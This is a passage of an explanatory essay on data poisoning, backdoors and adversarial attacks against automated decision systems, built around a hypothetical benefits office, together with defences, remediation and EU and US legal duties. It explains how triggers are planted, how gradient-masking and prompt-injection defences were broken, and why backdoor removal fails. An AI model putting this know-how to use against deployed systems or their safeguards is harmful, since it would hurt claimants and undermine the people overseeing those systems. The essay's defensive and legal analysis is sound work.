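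The protection is also uneven. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a network in this way on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of pictures in each category. The network recognised 93 per cent of cars in unaltered pictures and 67 per cent in attacked ones, but only 65 per cent and 17 per cent of cats. Ordinary training produced smaller gaps. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found that models for classifying faces can be easier to fool with pictures of some groups of people than of others.

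The same could happen with loans. An attacker with an ε of 0.08 can reverse any decision whose score is within 0.128 of the threshold. If 30 per cent of applicants in one group and 10 per cent in another score that close, members of the first group are three times as likely to have a decision the attacker can reverse, even if the model is equally accurate for both groups on untampered data.

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee for altered inputs much as voting does for training data. The program makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to each and takes the most common decision. With two possible decisions, that decision can't change as long as the total length of the alteration (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is less than:

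σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of copies that got the most common decision, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.1, the lender refuses about 887 of 1,000 noisy copies of Jonas's application. Φ⁻¹(0.887) is 1.21, so the guarantee covers changes with a total length of up to 0.121, or slightly less once the program allows for the limited number of copies. The guarantee doesn't cover the earlier attack, which changed three inputs by 0.08 each, for a total length of 0.139.

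More noise allows larger guarantees but hides more of the information. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) tested the method on photographs in 1,000 categories. With a σ of 0.25, the model was right on 67 per cent of them, and for 49 per cent it was right with a guarantee covering changes up to a length of 0.5. With a σ of 1, it was right on only 44 per cent. A length of 0.5 is very small for an image with about 150,000 inputs. Changing every input by a single brightness step gives a length of about 1.5, which is outside the guarantee.

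### Defences that later attacks broke

Many defences without a guarantee fail once an attacker studies them. Suppose the lender rounds each score to the nearest 0.05. A tiny change to Jonas's income now leaves his score at −0.10, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method changes nothing. The lender would look safe if tested with that method alone. But an attacker who knows about the rounding calculates the gradient from the unrounded formula and makes the same changes as before. Jonas's score becomes 0.008, the lender rounds it to 0, and he gets his loan.

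Vassilev and colleagues list several groups of published defences that failed in this way. One study broke ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, another broke seven defences, most of which hid the gradient, and a third broke 13 with attacks designed for each. Vassilev and colleagues say adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (proving mathematically how a model behaves) have held up best, though each reduces accuracy or requires more computing.

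Newer defences have not done better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences for language models, including some against prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although developers had originally reported success rates near zero for the majority. An office that buys a defence should ask who tried to break it, whether they knew how it worked and how long they had. If the seller tested it only against attacks that existed before the defence did, the reported figure is weak evidence of how well it would stop a determined attacker. The figure may still be useful for judging protection against less persistent attackers, such as fraudsters who only blur a logo.

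### Watching the system in use

Once the model is in use, the office needs test cases that the attacker could not have touched. It can have several caseworkers independently check a few hundred claims, store those claims separately from the archive and run every new version of the model on them. A program can also change one field at a time in each trusted claim and look for sudden jumps in the score. This would expose the fax box, but it would work much less well for a scan or a letter, which has too many possible triggers to try.

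Overall accuracy can stay high even when a small group is harmed, so the office should also count errors by group. Suppose it assesses 200 honest foreign nationals a month and normally flags 1 per cent of them wrongly, or two people on average. It sets an alarm to trigger an investigation whenever the number reaches six. If poisoning raises the error rate to 3 per cent, the alarm will go off in 56 per cent of months, so the office will probably notice within two or three. Without an attack, it will go off in only 1.6 per cent of months. But if the office monitors twelve such groups, at least one false alarm will occur in about 18 per cent of months, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

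This monitoring requires the office to know each claimant's group, which is sensitive information. It also relies on reviewers to recognise wrong flags, so it will miss those they uphold because of false records. Claims that the model wrongly passes need a different check, because no reviewer sees them. The office can investigate a random sample of paid claims, but the sample will usually miss rare attacks. If 20 of 100,000 claims use the fax trigger, a sample of 1,000 has an 18 per cent chance of including any of them.

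Whatever raises the alarm, the office can investigate only if it can reconstruct old decisions. For each one, it needs to keep the input data as they were at the time, where each item came from, the version of the model, the threshold, the score and what the reviewer did. If the log says only "0.62, flagged", nobody can later find out that someone had added €100 to Marta's income. (The next section covers when the law requires such logs.)

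### Finding and removing the poison

If someone altered only the input, the office can restore the correct record without changing the model. If someone poisoned the training data, the office has to find the false records first. With a complete ledger, it can list every change made from the contractor's account, restore the last signed version of the archive from before those changes and retrain the model.

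Without a ledger, the office has to work backwards from the model's behaviour. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how much a given output would change if a training record were missing. Starting from a fraudulent fax claim that the office paid, it could rank the old cases by how much they contributed to the low score. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) trains a second model to learn the backdoor as well as possible and everything else badly. Records that this model fits easily are probably poisoned. The method only works if the backdoor is easy to learn, which Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues doubt for realistic attacks with few poisoned records.

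The repair can fail if the office misses even a few records. Suppose it finds and deletes 40 of the 50 false fax cases and then retrains. In the ten that remain, "fax" still always goes with "honest", and no genuine case contradicts them, so the new model may well learn the same backdoor. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports this problem in experiments where an attacker had manipulated 1 per cent of the training data. Even when the researchers knew 80 per cent of the manipulated records and retrained without them, the effect remained.

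Retraining a large language model can cost millions. Researchers have therefore developed *machine unlearning*, which changes the weights of a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. Its original purpose was to honour people's requests to delete their data.

So far, machine unlearning works poorly against poisoning. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several practical methods and concluded they offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the owner had identified all the poisoned data, and still found that success varied greatly with the type of attack. When the number of mislabelled images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing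 methods get rapidly worse when the owner has found less than 80 per cent of the bad records.

One exception is selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parts of a network that matter most for the records to be forgotten. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed one simple backdoor when the researchers knew only 10 per cent of the poisoned images. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) refined the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. But this backdoor was a visible patch on images, and an owner who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't easily tell whether unlearning has worked.

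Attackers can also target unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who supply data designed to slow unlearning and then ask the organisation to delete that data. For a small model like the office's, restoring a trusted archive and retraining is safer than unlearning.

### Reopening past decisions

A repaired model will score the next claimant correctly, but it doesn't help people the office has already sanctioned. The office has to find those earlier sanction decisions and make them again.

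If the office logged the inputs, it can run every claim from the affected period through the clean model and list those whose result changes. In the example from the previous section, the office sanctioned 1,176 honest people while using the poisoned model, and 882 of them were still without their payments after appeals. Rescoring would find 588 of these. The clean model would have flagged the other 294 too, so the office can find them only by reviewing every sanction from that period, including those against real fraudsters.

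Rescoring does not correct the score if the attacker altered the input. The clean model will give Marta the same 0.62 as long as her payroll record contains the false €100. The office needs the original figure from her employer, and should also request the original figures for everyone else whose record the intruder could have changed.

Only a quarter of the people in the example appealed, so an office that waited for appeals would miss most of them. Those who didn't appeal may have believed that the office was right, or had no money for a lawyer. The office has to contact them itself, say what went wrong, stop collecting any supposed debts and repay what it withheld. After the Post Office scandal, the British Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed the convictions of hundreds of postal workers, so they did not have to win separate appeals. A poisoned model could also produce more wrong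 decisions than courts can review one at a time.

Correcting the office's own files may not be enough, because the office may have sent the fraud finding to other agencies, a debt collector or the police. Some harm also cannot be undone. A new decision can restore Marta's payments, but it cannot get back a flat she lost in the meantime.

The wrong decisions can also damage the next model. The office archived each of the 1,176 wrong sanctions as a case labelled "fraud". If it deletes the attacker's records but keeps these labels, the next model will learn from them to associate people like Marta with fraud. The labels will pass every signature check, because the office's own caseworkers entered them in good faith.

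## Legal duties and remedies

The AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, is the European Union law that deals most directly with these attacks. Article 15(5) requires "high-risk" AI systems to be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" try to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components that a developer trains further). "Where appropriate", a system must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

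These duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system. The hypothetical benefits office is both, because it built its own scoring model and uses it.

### What "appropriate" means

The Act sets no numerical threshold, such as how many false records a model must withstand. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read "appropriate" as an acknowledgement that complex models can't resist every attack, because nobody can foresee all attacks and attackers adapt to defences. The provider has to consider what the system is for and what the state of the art allows, then reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A defence that was adequate at launch may stop being adequate once someone publishes a way round it.

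The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues think this sets a slightly lower standard for attacks, since a provider has less control over outsiders than over its own mistakes.

The listed measures apply "where appropriate", which can be read as requiring the provider to examine the training data, the ready-made components, the model and its inputs separately, and decide which measures suit each. For the office's simple formula, a signed history of the archive would probably be appropriate, but adversarial training would do little about a false payroll record.

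The wording of Article 15(5) doesn't clearly cover insiders. A caseworker with permission to edit old cases is arguably neither "unauthorised" nor a "third party", although the later sentence on data poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker must be. Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, while the rule on accidental errors requires organisational measures too. The most useful protection against an insider may be an organisational measure, such as having a second person approve every changed label.

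A provider can also choose how to measure robustness. In the experiment on Lending Club loans, the same attack looked much milder when judged by how well the models ranked borrowers than by how many defaulters they identified. Nolte and colleagues want standards to specify which measure a provider should use.

### Which systems are high-risk

The Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or part of a product, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The second is when it has a use listed in Annex III. These uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, and certain uses in policing, migration and asylum.

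The office's scoring model probably falls under Annex III, because its scores help decide who gets paid. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement, such as that of the office's caseworkers, does not in itself stop a system from being high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. The scoring model profiles Marta, because it uses her personal data to estimate how likely she is to commit fraud. The language model that summarises her file is more likely to be exempt, although a false summary could harm her just as much.

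Annex III's list of high-risk biometric systems also excludes face checks that only confirm a person is who she claims to be. A selfie check like ID.me's may therefore fall outside the strictest rules, even though someone who fails it can lose her benefits.

### Data, logs and reports

Article 10 requires providers to manage their training data, including its origin, labelling and cleaning. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. This duty helps against fairness attacks because it applies whether or not anyone planted the bias. Article 4a, added in 2026, lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find bias when this is strictly necessary. In exceptional cases deployers may do the same, so an office could use such data to count errors by group.

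High-risk systems must keep logs automatically. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers and deployers must retain the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months. Suppose an office starts scoring claims with a poisoned model in January and discovers the attack on 1 December. If it kept logs only for the minimum period, it no longer has those from January to May and can't easily rescore the claims from those months.

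The rules are more specific for systems that identify people remotely, such as police facial recognition. The log must record the database searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law exempts the police or migration authorities. Police must document each search of recorded images in the case file. Defence lawyers would then have a better chance of learning about a search than in the cases of the Americans arrested after false matches.

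Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how humans will oversee the system, and how people can complain. Article 27 doesn't mention attackers, but the organization using the system must take account of the instructions from the system's provider, which must include foreseeable circumstances that could weaken the system's cybersecurity.

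Under Article 73, a provider must report serious incidents to the national regulator, usually within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider and the regulator. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's rights, it must also stop using the system.

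### When the duties begin

Almost none of these duties binds the benefits office yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. It moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. Legal 500 reported no further delay as of 20 November 2026.

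Marta may have to wait even longer. The rules cover a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the office launched its model in 2026, it could have until then to comply. It is debatable whether retraining the model each year counts as a significant design change. A private lender's old system could stay outside the rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

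National regulators get their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 73 and 86 (on explanations, below), but it did postpone the rules that define "high-risk". Because both articles apply only to high-risk systems, they are unlikely to help anyone before December 2027.

The standards will give "appropriate" a practical meaning. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal), regulators presume that the provider complies with the duties the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was out.

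The standard for Article 15(5), prEN 18282, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* shows that it went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. The draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack. It also requires tests for poisoning and adversarial examples, with stated assumptions about what the attacker knows. One clause covers language models, which Article 15(5) doesn't mention. A provider that can't reasonably use a technique may choose another if it justifies the change in its documentation. The draft expressly doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

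### Who has to tell Marta

Suppose an insider has relabelled 70 old cases, so that Marta's claim scores 0.605 instead of 0.43. A caseworker sees the travel refunds in her payroll record, mistakes them for hidden income and refuses the claim. Only the insider knows about the changed labels until an audit finds them months later.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already applies. Under the GDPR, unlawfully altering personal data counts as a breach, even if no data is stolen. The table compares the notices it requires with those required by the AI Act.

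| Duty | Who receives the information | Does Marta learn of the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use (AI Act, Article 26) | The claimant | No |
| Serious-incident report (AI Act, Articles 26 and 73) | The provider and the regulator | No |
| Breach report (GDPR, Article 33) | The data protection authority, normally within 72 hours | No |
| Breach notice (GDPR, Article 34) | People whose data the breach affected, if the risk is high | Probably only if someone altered her own data |
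| Explanation on request (AI Act, Article 86) | A person significantly affected by the decision | Perhaps, if the office already knows |

Oddly, the duty in the fourth row may not require notice to the person harmed. If someone adds €100 to Marta's payroll record, the breach concerns her data and she may be entitled to a notice. If someone relabels 70 old cases, the breach concerns the 70 people in those cases, although the harm falls on Marta. An office that read the duty narrowly would notify them but not her. If the office had properly anonymised the old cases, the GDPR wouldn't apply to those cases.

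### What she must prove

Marta's best remedy is an ordinary benefits appeal, where she has to show that she is entitled to the money but doesn't have to mention the attack. Her travel receipts can prove her entitlement even if nobody ever discovers the poisoning. The main danger is missing the deadline, because appeal periods often last only weeks and the audit found the changed labels months later. If she missed it, she would have to rely on national rules for reopening final decisions.

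The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and it lets her demand a copy of her data and the correction of errors. These rights work well against a false payroll figure. A score of 0.605 is harder to challenge, because the model calculated it correctly from the poisoned archive. But in *Nowak* (2017) the EU's Court of Justice said that accuracy depends on what the data are for, so she can argue that a score distorted by false labels is inaccurate as an estimate of fraud.

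The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the court held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The restriction would help someone whom a face check locked out without human review, but it would help Marta less because the office's caseworkers often overrule the model. Where the rule applies, she can ask for an explanation of how the system used her data. The office could truthfully tell her which of her figures raised her score, but she would not learn from this that someone had changed the labels used to train the model.

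To get compensation for the missed rent and distress, Marta has to prove an infringement of the GDPR, damage and a causal link between them. If the office reruns her claim on the restored archive and gets 0.43, that is strong evidence that the relabelling caused the flag. The office may reply that the caseworker's mistake caused the refusal, but the caseworker works for the office. Its defence is stronger if the only security failure concerned other people's files, because it is unclear whether Marta can claim compensation for a failure to protect their data.

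### Whether the attacker's crime is an excuse

A crime by an outsider does not automatically excuse the organization that was attacked. In 2019, hackers stole and published data about millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a successful attack does not prove that an agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency has to prove its security was adequate. The agency avoids liability for compensation only if it shows that it was in no way responsible for the damage.

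This shift in the burden of proof helps Marta because the office holds all the evidence about its own security. As *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* explains, Article 32 of the GDPR also requires technical and organisational measures in proportion to the risk. An office that let one person change 70 labels without a second signature would have to explain why. The GDPR already covers part of the gap that Article 15(5) leaves for attacks by insiders.

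Suppose instead that the poisoned model came from a software company with which Marta has no contract. A new EU directive on product liability covers software that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026, and claimants don't have to prove fault. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The supplier can't reduce its liability merely because a criminal exploited the defect. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost private data. It would help a patient whose tumour a poisoned program missed, but it doesn't cover Marta's lost benefit.

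Marta could still sue the supplier for negligence under national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made such claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. She can also sue the insider, if someone identifies him and he has money to pay damages. The office may be able to recover its own losses from the supplier under their contract.

The AI Act does not give people harmed by an attack on an AI system a right to compensation. They can complain to the regulator, which can order corrections and fine companies. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

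### The Framework Convention and the United States

The Council of Europe, which runs the European Court of Human Rights, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It would require states to provide effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems, and to keep enough information for affected people to contest decisions. For private companies, states may apply the treaty's duties directly or take other measures. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it had not taken effect by the end of 2025. The United States signed it in 2024, but signing alone does not oblige a state to carry out a treaty. Even in a state that ratifies the convention, an affected person would mostly depend on the national laws that put it into practice, because it has no court of its own.

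The United States has no general law like the AI Act. NIST's classification of attacks and its advice on defences are voluntary, so Marta could not sue an American agency just for ignoring them, though she could cite them as evidence of what a careful agency would do. NIST's guidance may matter more in Europe. Lewis Silkin, a British law firm, suggested in 2024 that companies start from NIST's report when working out what Article 15 requires, because the Act explains so little.

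American claimants get more help from the Constitution. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system that led it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and in 2022 the state's highest court allowed victims to claim damages from the state. A claimant doesn't have to show why the system was wrong, so she should be able to bring the same kind of claim after an attack. If the false figure came from a commercial payroll database, federal credit-reporting law may also entitle her to dispute it. That law would not help her find poisoned labels in an agency's own archive.

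### When tampering is a computer crime

Lawmakers wrote most computer-crime laws with intruders in mind. The main treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, requires states to punish unauthorised access to computers, the alteration of data "without right" and computer-related fraud. Many attacks on AI systems involve no break-in, so these laws cover some attacks better than others.

| Act | Likely legal position |
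|---|---|
| Breaking into a payroll database to add €100 | Computer crime almost everywhere |
| Relabelling cases with permission to edit them | Probably a crime in Europe; less clear under US computer-crime law |
| Submitting a forged payslip | Fraud or forgery, whoever or whatever reads it |
| Painting one's face to avoid a police camera | Usually no computer crime, though some places ban masks at protests |
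| Publishing false pages on one's own website | Usually no computer crime, even if they are meant for language models |

The doubt in the second row comes from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who took money to look up a number plate had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter. A caseworker who relabels files could make the same argument. Prosecutors could still try to charge her under the law's provision on intentional damage to data, or charge her with fraud or bribery.

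Publishing false data is even harder to prosecute as hacking, because a propagandist who fills his own website with lies doesn't enter anyone's computer. The developer's program copies the pages from his site. Laws on fraud, defamation or foreign interference may apply in some cases. A general offence of publishing data that misleads an AI system would be dangerous, since it could cover satire, honest mistakes and the artists who use Nightshade. It would also give a government that calls its critics liars another way to prosecute them.

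Ryan Calo and colleagues found in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018) that it is unclear whether American computer-crime law covers someone who fools a model without breaking into the system. The same uncertainty affects researchers and auditors. To find out whether the benefits office's model treats foreign nationals unfairly, an auditor might submit pairs of invented claims that differ only in nationality. She would be making false statements to a public authority and might also be breaking the website's terms of use.

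In a 2020 case about researchers who wanted to test job websites for discrimination using fake profiles, a federal court in Washington held that breaking a website's terms of use was not by itself a crime under the federal computer-crime law. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people under that law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting, and it protects tests for security flaws more clearly than tests for bias. In Europe the law varies by country. Since 2023, for example, Belgium has protected people who look for security flaws, provided they report what they find and meet other conditions.

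An auditor is safest with the office's written permission. But an office with something to hide can refuse, and Marta may depend on an outsider to find what the office missed.

### The case for stricter duties

People can do almost nothing to prevent a poisoned model from harming them. Marta can't inspect the archive or choose another benefits office. The office decides whether to use a model, who may edit its data and how long to keep the records. It can also prevent some attacks cheaply, for instance by requiring a second signature when someone changes a label. These are good reasons to make the office bear the cost of an attack, and not to let an old system run until 2030 without the Act's protections.

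The usual objection is that nobody can guarantee robustness. Lewis Silkin quotes NIST as saying that developers have "no foolproof defence", and the published attacks on defences and the draft standard support this. If the law punished offices for every successful attack, it would punish careful offices as much as careless ones. A careful office might give up a useful model, or go back to human judgement that is no fairer and much harder to test. Smaller offices and suppliers would find the risk hardest to bear.

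That is a strong objection to a duty to resist every attack, but it has little force against duties that the office can always carry out, even without a robust model. The office can keep the history of its data for as long as people can challenge its decisions, notify everyone whose claim a poisoned model scored, reopen those claims and repay what it wrongly withheld. Repayment shouldn't depend on fault, because Marta was entitled to the money all along.

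These duties also have drawbacks. With longer logs, the office stores more personal data, which someone could steal. An office that must write to thousands of people after discovering an attack has a reason not to look for one. The law would therefore have to require regular checks, preferably by someone outside the office. The AI Act requires providers to test and monitor high-risk systems, but under Annex III most providers, including the benefits office, can assess their own compliance.
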